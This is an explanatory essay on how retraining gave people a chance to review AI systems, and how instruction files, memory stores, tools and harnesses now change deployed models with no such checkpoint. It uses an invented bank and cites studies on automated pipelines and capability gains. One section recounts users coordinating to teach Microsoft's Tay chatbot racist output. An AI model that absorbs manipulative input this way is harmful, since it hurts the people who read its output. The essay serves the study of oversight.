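# Retraining as a Point of Human Review, and What Replaces It When AI Systems Learn in Context

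## How AI systems are changed before and after release

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) system gets most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. People can change that behaviour before release by training the system, and after release by training it again or by altering the text, stored notes and software around it. A narrow system, built for one task, usually needed new training for every new task, which gave people a chance to review it before it was used again. A general model can take on a new task from a paragraph of instructions, often without anyone having to approve the change first. It is an open question whether something else can replace retraining as an occasion for review.

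### A narrow system and its retraining

A hypothetical bank in 2018 runs a complaint classifier, a program that sorts each customer complaint into one of a few categories so that it reaches the right team. The classifier is a narrow system because it cannot do other tasks, such as writing a reply or translating a letter.

Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a neural network, the design behind today's general models, a weight is the strength of one connection between two simple processing nodes. Training finds useful values for the weights by repeated correction. The invented bank's staff collect old complaints and label each with its correct category. An algorithm runs a complaint through the network, measures how far the output is from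 the correct category, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next complaint. After many rounds, the staff stop the algorithm and the weights stop changing.

A classifier with fixed weights becomes less accurate as conditions change, and Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same; the bank's customers might start sending short app messages instead of letters. In concept drift, the right answer itself changes, for instance because the bank has moved overdraft complaints to a new team. Concept drift usually takes more work to fix, since someone has to label new examples. Both are changes in the classifier's surroundings. Behavioural drift is a gradual change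 in the system's own behaviour away from the behaviour that people assessed, so a classifier with fixed weights cannot show it.

A stale classifier can be remedied by retraining, which means changing a model's weights with new data to fit it to a new task or new conditions. Afdideh and colleagues list the usual triggers as a scheduled date, a fall in performance, an alarm from drift monitoring, a change in the systems that feed the model, or a person's decision. The invented bank retrains its classifier four times a year, on a schedule. Its staff add recent complaints to the training data, run the algorithm again and deploy the new weights. The classifier does not change between those dates, so the same version handles complaints from the first day of the quarter to the last.

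### General models

Adding a new task took more work than updating the software for a new quarter. If the bank of 2018 had also wanted software to judge how urgent a complaint was, it would have needed another set of labelled examples and another training run. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) named the kind of model that loosened this requirement. Developers train a foundation model, or general model, on broad data and can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The broad training, known as pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so the others adapt existing models.

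Fine-tuning is the older way to adapt a pre-trained model. It trains the model's existing weights further on examples of a single task, so it is a form of retraining. It typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). That paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model (a model that predicts the next piece of a text) with 175 billion weights, and was the first prominent demonstration that a model could often manage without fine-tuning.

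Brown and colleagues described each task to GPT-3 in the prompt, the text that the model receives, without changing the model's weights. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record, even against fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult. A 2019 attempt with a smaller model scored only 4% on another question set, Natural Questions. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

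### How in-context learning works

GPT-3 was doing in-context learning, which means carrying out a new task from instructions or examples in the input, with the weights unchanged. For example, someone at the bank might type three complaints, each followed by a letter, and then a fourth without one. The letters have no meaning of their own, so the model can infer what they mean only from the first three complaints.

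| Complaint in the prompt | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| My card was stolen on holiday | A | B |
| The branch closed ten minutes early | B | A |
| Someone has taken £90 from my account | A | B |
| The queue was forty minutes long | *model's answer:* B | *model's answer:* A |

The model uses its weights to turn the whole text into activations, temporary numbers that exist only while the model works on that text. Components called attention heads move information from earlier parts of the text to the last position, where the model produces the next piece. In the first version, the thefts are labeled A and the inconvenience is labeled B, so B is the most likely continuation after the queue. In the second version, the labels are swapped, so A becomes the most likely continuation. The weights are the same in both versions. Because the activations disappear afterwards, the three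 cases have no effect on a new prompt that leaves them out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier results affect a later call only if a person or a program adds them to the next prompt.

How do separate examples turn into one rule? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked on this with function vectors, which are patterns of activation that represent a task. Researchers can extract such a vector from a prompt with examples, insert it while the model processes a prompt that has none, and often get the model to perform the task anyway. To find what a single example contributes, Wang and colleagues blocked the last position from seeing any example but that one and recorded the resulting vector. They then tried to rebuild the full vector *v* as a sum of these parts:

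*v* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the vector from the first example alone and *a*₁ is its weight. The rebuilt vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one (an average similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 would be identical), and inserting it recovered most of the effect. The real vector is therefore roughly a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual examples, with unequal weights. When two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, the relevant attention heads gave more weight to the clear examples, which fitted only one. In one test with ten examples, the clear examples' share of attention rose from 32% to 61% when the model could use information from the other examples in processing each one.

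These were toy tasks, such as matching countries to capitals, and a bank's instructions are much messier. The main results also come from a model with about two billion weights. Some broader support comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which disabled different attention heads in 12 models of up to seven billion weights. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors reduced few-shot accuracy far more than disabling the heads that find and copy repeated text, and the gap was wider in larger models.

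There is also a mathematical result that bears on what "the weights stay fixed" is worth as a reassurance. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the building block from which these models are made, and proved that text in the prompt has exactly the effect that a certain small change to the weights would have had:

*T*_W(*C*, *x*) = *T*_{W+ΔW}(*x*)

On the left, a block with weights *W* processes the input *x* together with the context *C*, such as the three labelled complaints. On the right, the same block processes *x* alone, with its weights changed by Δ*W*, and produces the same output. This equivalence doesn't mean the model is secretly being trained, because no computer actually changes the weights and Δ*W* differs for each input. But it does mean that someone who confirms a model's weights haven't changed since last month learns very little about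 its behaviour if the prompt is different.

A few examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. The largest model's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. None of these models had been further trained as a chat assistant. In one model that had, the effect was much smaller when the prompt used the usual chat format.

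The evidence is more mixed when the labels are ordinary words with their meanings reversed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model in its tests could learn reversed labels from the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for small models. This is why the invented example uses bare letters. A bank could not be sure whether three examples would override a word's normal meaning.

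### Four routes of change

In 2026, the invented bank no longer uses the classifier. It rents a general model from a developer to handle 1,000 complaints a day. The model reads each complaint, asks the customer questions, writes the reply and can give refunds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The bank's assistant is a system, and the model is one part of it. The assistant has four routes of change, which are ways a deployed system's behaviour can change.

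The first is its instructions. The bank keeps these in an instruction file, standing text that the model receives before each complaint. A system prompt, the text that a developer or business places ahead of the user's words, is one kind of instruction file. The bank's file covers the categories, the tone of replies and the cases that must go to a person. An employee can rewrite one sentence of it in the morning, and the change will apply to every complaint that afternoon.

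The assistant can also change through its memory store, which is text or data that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. A saved note might record that a customer prefers phone calls, or that a certain card fault usually ends in a refund. The store is useful because information that arose after training, or that is private to one customer, has to reach the model through the software around it at the moment of use, as Qiu (2026) observes in *Context Scaling*.

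Tools are software that a model can use to look something up or to act. The bank's assistant has a tool that can issue refunds of up to £200 each. Without it, the same model could only reply to a request for money back. If the bank raised the cap to £500, the assistant could issue larger refunds even though no instruction, note or weight had changed.

Lastly, the weights can change. The developer may replace the model with a newer version, or the bank may pay for fine-tuning on its own complaints. This is the only one of the four routes that the 2018 classifier had.

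### Levels of continual learning

Some of these changes need a person to make them, while others happen through use. Continual learning is the second kind, in which a system keeps adapting after release through its context, a memory store or its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen system, which does not adapt, with three levels of continual learning. It defines a turn as one exchange with the system, and a session as a series of turns that share one context window, which is the text the model can take in at once.

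They describe all of these systems with one expression. The system draws its output from

*p*(· | *z*, *x*)

where *x* is the input, *z* is the system's internal state, and *p* gives the probability of every output that the system could produce (the dot stands for the output, and the bar means "given"). Because the system draws from a range of possible outputs, even a frozen one may word two replies differently. What stays constant is the set of probabilities. The levels differ in which parts of *z* can change through use.

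| Level | What *z* contains | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The weights and fixed set-up, the same for every input | The assistant treats each message as if it were the first |
| In-context | The same, plus the earlier turns of the current session | A customer's second message gets a reply that takes account of the first |
| Storage-based | Fixed weights, plus whatever the memory store holds | A note from March affects a reply in June |
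| Parameter-based | Weights that experience has altered since release | The model's weights change overnight in response to the day's complaints |

A system can combine several levels. Chat products with memory already work at the in-context and storage-based levels, while Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment as an active research area. The invented assistant also works at those two levels, and its overnight weight update in the table is hypothetical.

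The full notation for the state after turn *t* of session *s* is *z*ₛ,ₜ. After each turn, an update rule computes the next state from the input, the output and any external feedback. In a frozen system, *z*ₛ,ₜ always equals *z*₀,₀, the state at release, so only the input *x* matters. Suppose a customer of the invented bank writes on Monday, "You charged me twice for one transfer," and another customer sends the same words on Friday, so *x* is identical. If the assistant saved a note on Wednesday that double charges normally deserve a refund, then *z* is different on Friday, and the chance of a refund may be different too, even though no staff member has changed anything.

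The levels do not match the four routes one for one. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from a developer, because neither is continuous, automatic adaptation to experience. By the same reasoning, the levels exclude an employee's edit to the instruction file and a higher refund cap. Pacchiardi and colleagues class tools and permissions as "affordances", features of the deployment that make certain actions possible. All of these can still change what a customer receives, so anyone responsible for the assistant has to track deliberate changes as well as those that arise through use.

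In these terms, the 2018 classifier was a frozen system that staff replaced four times a year, so each value of *z* lasted about three months. The assistant's state can change with every complaint it handles, a thousand times a day, so a test result from Monday may not describe the system on Tuesday.

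## What the retraining step let people check

The invented bank retrained its complaint classifier only because accuracy slipped. Each time, though, the old version kept running while staff gathered data, trained a new version and decided whether to install it. That interval was a retraining checkpoint, an occasion for human review and approval that retraining creates whether or not anyone intended it. When a general model takes on a new task without retraining, the interval disappears, along with whatever people did in it. Some organisations used the interval carefully, but some of the largest had automated most of it before general models arrived.

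### Six functions in one quarterly update

Suppose it is April 2018 and the invented bank's classifier is due for an update. The retraining step has six functions, which are worth separating because a substitute might restore only some of them.

Retraining let people check, among other things, whether to take on a task at all. Suppose the head of complaints at a bank wants the classifier to judge urgency too. The labels for that cost money, so someone has to request funding. When the bank considers the request, it can ask whether a program should decide which customers wait, which it might otherwise never discuss, and it can refuse. This check does little in an ordinary quarter, when the task is the same as before.

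The analysts then inspect the data, which consists of 12,000 complaints from the past three months, labeled by a dozen staff. Two people independently label the same 500 complaints and disagree on 60. Most of the 60 concern overdrafts, because the bank moved those complaints to a new team in February and some staff still use the old category. The analysts correct the labels before training. They also record each complaint's provenance, meaning where it came from, so they can find and remove a bad batch later.

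Training then gives the bank a fixed version to test. The analysts run it on 1,000 labelled complaints that they kept out of training, and it sorts 900 of them correctly. If those complaints are typical, the standard formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

so the true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. The calculation takes for granted that a single set of weights produced all 1,000 answers and will also handle next month's complaints. The analysts also run a regression test, a fixed set of cases that they rerun after each change to see whether anything that worked has got worse. The old version sorted 94 of 100 card-theft complaints correctly. The new one manages 85.

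The bank has made its head of complaints responsible for judging whether that drop matters. The head of complaints reads the results, refuses to install the new version and asks for more card-theft examples in the training data. The next version scores 95, and the head of complaints signs the approval. Unlike a test score, the signature identifies a person who could have said no and who will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong.

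An engineer saves the new weights as version 10, along with the training data and test results, and keeps version 9. If complaints start reaching the wrong team, the engineer can reinstall version 9 within minutes. Returning a system to an earlier recorded state like this is called a rollback. It is easy here because everything that retraining changed is in one file, but it cannot undo the harm to customers whose complaints already went to the wrong team.

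All this takes three weeks and a good deal of staff time. The delay and expense keep the number of changes down to four a year, which a few people can review properly, and discourage anyone from adding a task on a whim. They protect the bank in this way, though nobody there would list them as safeguards. But they hold up improvements as much as mistakes, so customers spend those three weeks with a classifier that the bank knows is out of date.

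### Where the argument comes from

This argument draws on writers who were mostly arguing about something else. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a large collection of services, each for a bounded task, and need not be a single all-purpose agent. As part of his case, he described how makers of self-driving cars pool the cars' experience and train one model for all of them, instead of having each car learn from its own trips. *N* cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any one car's chance of meeting a given error is at most 1/*N*. Drexler thought cars learning alone could not compete.

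Testing before release is a by-product of the same arrangement. The improved software is in one place before it goes out to the cars, so developers can test it there. This is the closest Drexler comes to describing an unplanned checkpoint, and it covers only one of the bank's six functions. Elsewhere, Drexler argues that human guidance is typically essential to the value and safety of an application. He lists the stages of development from selecting the task through design, training and testing to feedback and upgrades, so the role for people also includes deciding whether to take on a task.

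Drexler sees delay as a drawback, however. The report distinguishes participation, in which a person acts inside the development process and may hold it up, from guidance and monitoring, which can happen outside it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for trouble so that someone can intervene. Basic AI research could therefore run at full speed and still have human oversight. Drexler limits this claim to basic research and expects many applications that directly affect people to need extensive human involvement. The bank's classifier is such an application, and the bank's head of complaints participates in Drexler's sense, because the new version can't be used until it is signed off.

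Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that separate services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything. But Ngo doubted that the services would stay separate. Many tasks draw on the same abilities, so merging the services would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could learn new tasks as fast as people do and no longer needed constant retraining. Ngo was discussing which design would win, and did not mention that less retraining would mean fewer occasions for review. But if a checkpoint exists only because retraining is slow and expensive, competition will tend to remove it. Ngo expected similar pressure on people themselves, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI system's strategic advice.

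Ngo has proved closer to right about retraining, because developers now pay for general training once and spread the cost over thousands of uses. Drexler was right that services would still specialise, and a small specialised model is often cheaper to run. But the hypothetical bank of 2026 creates its complaint assistant by writing an instruction file, so no training run marks the point at which a general model became a complaint handler. Because services share a base model, one flaw can also appear in many of them.

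Another difficulty, which also applies to narrow systems, is that the argument depends on a clear division between training and deployment. The two differ in several ways that usually coincide. During training, the weights change, mistakes do little harm and the model typically has no contact with the public. During deployment, the weights often stay fixed, mistakes can hurt people and developers don't control the inputs. Developers can mix these conditions by continuing to train a model that already serves customers, or by letting a model search the live web during training. The bank's analysts needed a version whose weights had stopped changing and whose mistakes could not yet reach a customer. Retraining gives people a chance to test a new version before release only if it includes a period when both conditions hold.

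### Retraining without a reviewer

At many companies no such period existed, or only software used it. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,000 pipelines at Google, each a chain of programs that collects data, trains a model and puts it into service. The pipelines supported products such as advertising, video recommendation and maps, and trained more than 450,000 models in about four months. Most produced roughly one model a day, but the average was seven updates a day, and 1.12% of the pipelines made more than 100. At 100 models a day, a reviewer working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each.

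Software did much of the checking instead. The pipelines ran on TFX, a Google platform. *TFX* (Modi, Koo and colleagues, 2017) describes the platform's modules for analysing and validating data and models, which can block a release if the data contain errors or the new model's scores are too low. According to Xin and colleagues, only about half of the pipelines used these modules, though some of the others may have had their own checks.

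Around four in five newly trained models never went into service. Some may have failed strict checks, but a model could also go unused because it was no better than the old one, or because the system limited how often it accepted replacements. Xin and colleagues regarded the unused models largely as wasted computing, and trained a predictor that could have avoided half of the waste without delaying any useful release. *Continuous Training for Production ML in the TensorFlow Extended (TFX) Platform*, also from Google, likewise treats an interruption to a pipeline as harmful, because the model in service becomes stale. These engineers saw the delay that gave the invented bank time to think as a fault to remove. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) goes further and calls automation a necessity, because models in production change too often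 for a data scientist to manage by hand.

Automatic checks have their own way of failing, which Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, explain from their work at Meta. Jobs there retrained models every few hours or days. Each job tried the new version on a hold-out set, a small batch of recent examples that it had kept out of training, and a version that passed replaced the old one. Their example is a new release of the Facebook app in which the audio does not work:

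1. The records of how people use the app now contain false information about sound, and the model that ranks their news feed performs worse.
2. The next job trains a new version on those records. The hold-out examples probably contain the same fault, so the new version passes.
3. Engineers repair the audio. Performance suffers again, because the model has adapted to the faulty records.

Finding and fixing such a bug often took longer than the gap between retraining runs, so bad data could reach a new model before anyone fixed the bug. Meta's engineers had tried an alert for any input whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. It gave so many false alarms that they silenced it and eventually abandoned the method. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues built a replacement that groups related inputs and compares each new batch of data with summaries of many earlier ones. In a case study on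 Instagram data, its precision (the share of alerts that were genuine) averaged 2.1 times that of the comparison method. A human inspector might not have done better, because a single batch could contain several petabytes of data across tens of thousands of inputs, too much for anyone to read the way the bank's analysts read 500 complaints.

Some recommendation systems did away with the interval. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training after release. It turns clicks and likes into training examples as they arrive and sends changed weights to the live service every few minutes. Most of these weights represent individual users and items. The weights that all predictions share change more slowly, so the system updates them less often. Engineers can still test a new design after it has trained on past data, but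 they cannot test in advance the version that will be running the next day.

ByteDance's system also saves a copy of its training weights once a day so that it can recover if a machine fails. Liu and colleagues judged that losing a day's updates on one machine was tolerable. The copies could also be used for a crude rollback, although that was not their purpose. *WeiPS* (2020) names Baidu, Alibaba and Weibo as other companies that used online learning to keep up with users' interests.

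Automatic release also appears in proposals for lending. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, describes a pipeline that retrains its model on a schedule, for example once a year, or after a drift warning. If the new model scores better than the current one, the pipeline stores it as a new version and deploys it automatically, at first to a small share of live traffic. A yearly schedule would leave plenty of time for a person to approve each update, so the need for speed alone does not explain the choice to automate.

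### Tay

People may also deliberately teach a chatbot to misbehave if it learns from the public. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as a conversational experiment. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's report *Tay*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but that some users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets.

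Tay is an early failure of learning from users, but it is unclear what it learned, or how. Some of its offensive tweets were users' own words, repeated on request, while others were Tay's own. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so it is uncertain whether the weights had changed, or a memory store, or only the conversation in progress. The answer affects what human review could have achieved. If Tay repeated whatever people asked it to on its first day, a tester could have discovered that before launch, but not a response that Tay picked up from users afterwards. Catching such a response would have required someone to review what Tay was learning before it used it in public, and the experiment lasted less than a day.

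### Where people still made the decision

Automation was less complete elsewhere. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems for uses including chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The researchers had expected evaluation and release to be largely automatic, but found a great deal of manual work. Retraining ran automatically, at intervals from an hour to a few months. No one reported a scientific method for choosing the interval, and one engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". But engineers personally reviewed the test results and authorised a new version's move from test machines to a small group of users, and then to everyone. They presumably reviewed a new design more closely than an hourly refresh of an old one.

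Some of this review was thorough. At one company, three people met every week to go through failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases for later tests. An engineer at another company recalled that someone had swapped two variables in the training code. The model's training accuracy was high, so the mistake went unnoticed until a colleague read the code. Makers of self-driving cars and other high-stakes systems had separate teams to keep the tests up to date.

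Elsewhere, review was limited. One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Another had to wait at least two weeks to learn how a model was performing on live data. At one company, the product team would approve full release if a change led significantly more people to subscribe, but a rise in subscriptions is weak evidence of whether the model treats anyone badly. The interviews did not cover fairness, risk or data governance, so they don't show how often reviewers looked for harm.

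Engineers could also avoid retraining. One had a model that kept misidentifying the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the data, so the engineer added a simple rule that matched similar spellings. Others put filters around their models, such as one that stopped a customer-service chatbot from guessing a shop's opening hours. The filters accumulated, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. The work of retraining discouraged hasty changes at the invented bank, but it led these engineers to make changes outside the model, where they didn't have to take a new model through the stages of release. Engineers could therefore change a narrow system without retraining long before anyone could redirect a general model with a paragraph of instructions.

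### What made a checkpoint real

Guides for engineers differ on whether a person belongs in the process. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends automating everything from data collection to deployment, because manual steps are slow and error-prone, but allows for human inspection when a system is critical to the business. *Continuous Deep Learning* (2022) includes a model validator, separate from the data scientist who builds the model, whose approval triggers the release. A separate role helps, but a validator who looks only at a hold-out score would have passed Meta's faulty models too.

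Evidence from practice suggests that whether retraining gave people a real chance to check a model depended first on timing. The new version had to stay fixed, and away from most users, for longer than it took someone to find a serious fault. The staged releases that engineers described to Shankar, Garcia and colleagues often met that condition, and some took several months. Meta's pipelines often did not, because retraining ran faster than repairs. ByteDance's live updates had no waiting period.

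A check was also more useful if it relied on information that the training data could not have corrupted, such as an old set of regression cases or a colleague's reading of the code. And someone had to be able to refuse a new version without causing a worse problem. Refusing is easier with complaints than with a news feed, where Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues warn that blocking too many updates leaves stale models in service. Automatic release may have been sensible for video recommendations, since a poor one does little damage and is soon replaced, but it is harder to defend for loan decisions.

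By these standards, the invented bank's checkpoint was real in April 2018, when the head of complaints sent a version back. If the same person had signed every version unread, the bank would still have had its three-week delay and its saved copy of version 9, but the approval would have been nominal. A Google pipeline whose software could block a bad model would then have had the stronger check.

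## Which checks are lost when a system changes without retraining

In 2026, the invented bank's complaint assistant changes far more often than its old classifier, which the bank retrained four times a year. Staff edit the assistant's instruction file about once every working day, or 260 times a year. The assistant saves a note after roughly one complaint in five, or 200 a day and 73,000 a year. The bank also adjusts a tool about once a month, and the model's developer releases a new version about three times a year.

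Nobody could give all of these changes the attention that a retraining got. Three weeks of review for each instruction edit would add up to 780 weeks, or fifteen years, of review every year. The bank could have people read all the notes, which at two minutes each would take about 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job. But a reader can't tell from a note how it will affect later replies, especially in combination with other notes, and 73,000 notes make about 2.7 billion pairs. The bank could instead rerun its 1,000 test complaints after each new note, but the assistant would then answer 200,000 test complaints a day alongside 1,000 real ones.

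### Six functions and four routes

The table below compares the six functions of the old retraining step across the four routes by which the invented assistant can change. The entries are based on the assumptions that the bank has added no new safeguards since 2018 and that the weights change only when the developer releases a new version. "Kept" means the function works about as well as it did for the classifier, and "lost" means the change gives no one an occasion to perform it.

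| Function | Instructions | Memory store | Tools | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to take on a task | **Lost.** One sentence can add a task, with no request for funding | **Lost.** Notes can add up to a practice that nobody proposed | **Weakened.** Someone must connect a new tool, but can raise a refund cap in seconds | **Weakened.** The developer decides what to train for, and the bank decides only whether to switch |
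| Inspecting the data | **Kept.** The text is short and readable | **Weakened.** Each note is readable, but there are 200 a day | **Weakened.** Staff can see the settings, but not everything the tool will return | **Lost.** The bank never sees the training data |
| Testing a fixed version | **Weakened.** Staff can test a new file, but the notes that go with it keep changing | **Lost.** The store changes about 200 times a day | **Weakened.** Staff can use test accounts, but live data will differ | **Kept**, if the developer lets the bank hold one version fixed |
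| Approval by a named person | **Lost.** Whoever edits the file also puts it into use | **Lost.** The assistant writes the notes itself | **Weakened.** Someone controls access, but may not know about complaints | **Weakened.** The bank can refuse only until the developer retires the old version |
| Rollback | **Kept.** Staff can restore the old text | **Weakened.** Deleting a note leaves later notes that depended on it | **Kept.** Staff can restore the old setting | **Weakened.** The developer controls the old version |
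| Delay and expense | **Lost.** An edit takes minutes | **Lost.** A note takes no staff time | **Weakened.** Connecting a tool takes work, but changing a setting doesn't | **Weakened.** Training is slow, but switching is quick |

The memory store fares worst, with four functions lost and none kept. The bank is better placed to inspect an instruction file than it was to inspect the classifier, because the file is easier to read than 12,000 labelled complaints and easier to restore than a set of weights. But nothing makes anyone stop and inspect it. Getting the system to judge urgency would have needed a funding request in 2018, and now takes one added sentence: "deal with urgent complaints first".

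Changing the weights is the only route that still resembles the old arrangement, but another company now does part of the review. The developer's staff may inspect the data and test the new version thoroughly, but they don't know about the bank's overdraft team. The bank's analysts can't look for mislabelled examples because they never receive the data.

### How much can change with fixed weights

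A missing check would matter little if prompts, notes and tools could make only small differences. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure those differences. They reviewed "post-training enhancements", which are techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

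CEG = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount a model without the enhancement would have needed to match the enhanced one. A gain of 5 means the technique improved performance as much as training with five times the computation would have.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and several had gains above 20. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but less on others. Asking the model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests. An agent program, in which a model hands sub-tasks to copies of itself and keeps notes, gave a gain of more than 10 on a coding test but cost about 80 times as much to run.

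The paper's title rules out only "expensive" retraining, and many of the techniques involve fine-tuning, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Toolformer, for example, is a model of 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. Fine-tuning is still retraining, and it produces a new version to test. For a bank whose model has fixed weights, the relevant figures are those for worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and agents.

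These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one test also doesn't make a model better in general, whereas more training tends to. But they sensibly recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that developers should bring in protective measures before a model's tested abilities reach a dangerous level, because someone may improve the model afterwards.

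By 2026 this had become an argument about where oversight should happen. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model, and divide the current ones into three kinds.

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
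- Systems gain comes from the tools, prompts and programs around a model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and its testers didn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Its size is hard to estimate because outsiders can't get access to test it.

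The invented bank could produce all three in a week by letting the model reason for longer about difficult complaints, connecting it to the refund tool and giving it customers' full transaction histories. Goemans and colleagues point out that most systems built on leading models don't meaningfully advance what AI can do, and a complaint assistant surely doesn't. They are concerned with dangerous abilities that a developer fails to find before release. The bank's concern is more modest but has the same cause, since the developer tested the model without the bank's refund tool or its customers' records.

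Researchers now often use the word "harness" for what surrounds a fixed model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) defines it as the model's prompts, skills, tools, memory, context and the logic that coordinates them, which covers three of the bank's four routes. Later measurements of how much a harness affects performance vary widely. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which one model's score on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, differed by up to 28 percentage points depending on the harness. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes an optimised harness that raised a fixed model's accuracy on a search test by only 1.8 points, from 26.8% to 28.6%. Some of the larger gains may be partly illusory. *Harness-Delta Attribution* warns that developers sometimes tune a harness on the same benchmark they use to report its success, which makes it hard to tell a real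 improvement from a good fit to the test.

### Whether the base model still sets the limits

Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level still depends on the base model. This is their answer to the objection that such improvements only draw out what the model could already do. They concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier.

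Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested the objection. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness around a fixed model, then checked whether the model could solve new problems (expansion) or only solved familiar ones more reliably (elicitation). To separate the two, they ran every task many times and measured pass@*k*, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in *k* attempts.

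On LawBench, where the task was to identify the criminal charges in a case, a model with about 20 billion weights and an optimised harness beat one with about 120 billion weights and a basic harness by 16 percentage points when each had one attempt per case. With eleven attempts the larger model was ahead, and with 64 it led by 60% to 56%. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from cases it could already solve occasionally. On the hard questions in two other tests, no selected harness did better than a basic harness with either a larger model or the same model using more reasoning.

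The objection is largely right about the limits of ability, but there are exceptions when a harness can fetch new information. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic harness never found the relevant page in 128 attempts, because its second search only restated the question. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times.

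But the distinction is much less comforting for someone who has to approve a system. If a model does something with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Suppose the invented assistant wrongly refunds a certain kind of complaint 2% of the time. The probability that it makes this mistake at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73, so a thorough tester would probably learn that the mistake is possible. If a new sentence in the instruction file raises the rate to 60%, that probability rises only to nearly 100%, but the number of wrong refunds goes up thirtyfold. Kim and colleagues would class this as elicitation because the model could already make the mistake, but each customer gets one reply, and the bank pays for every wrong refund.

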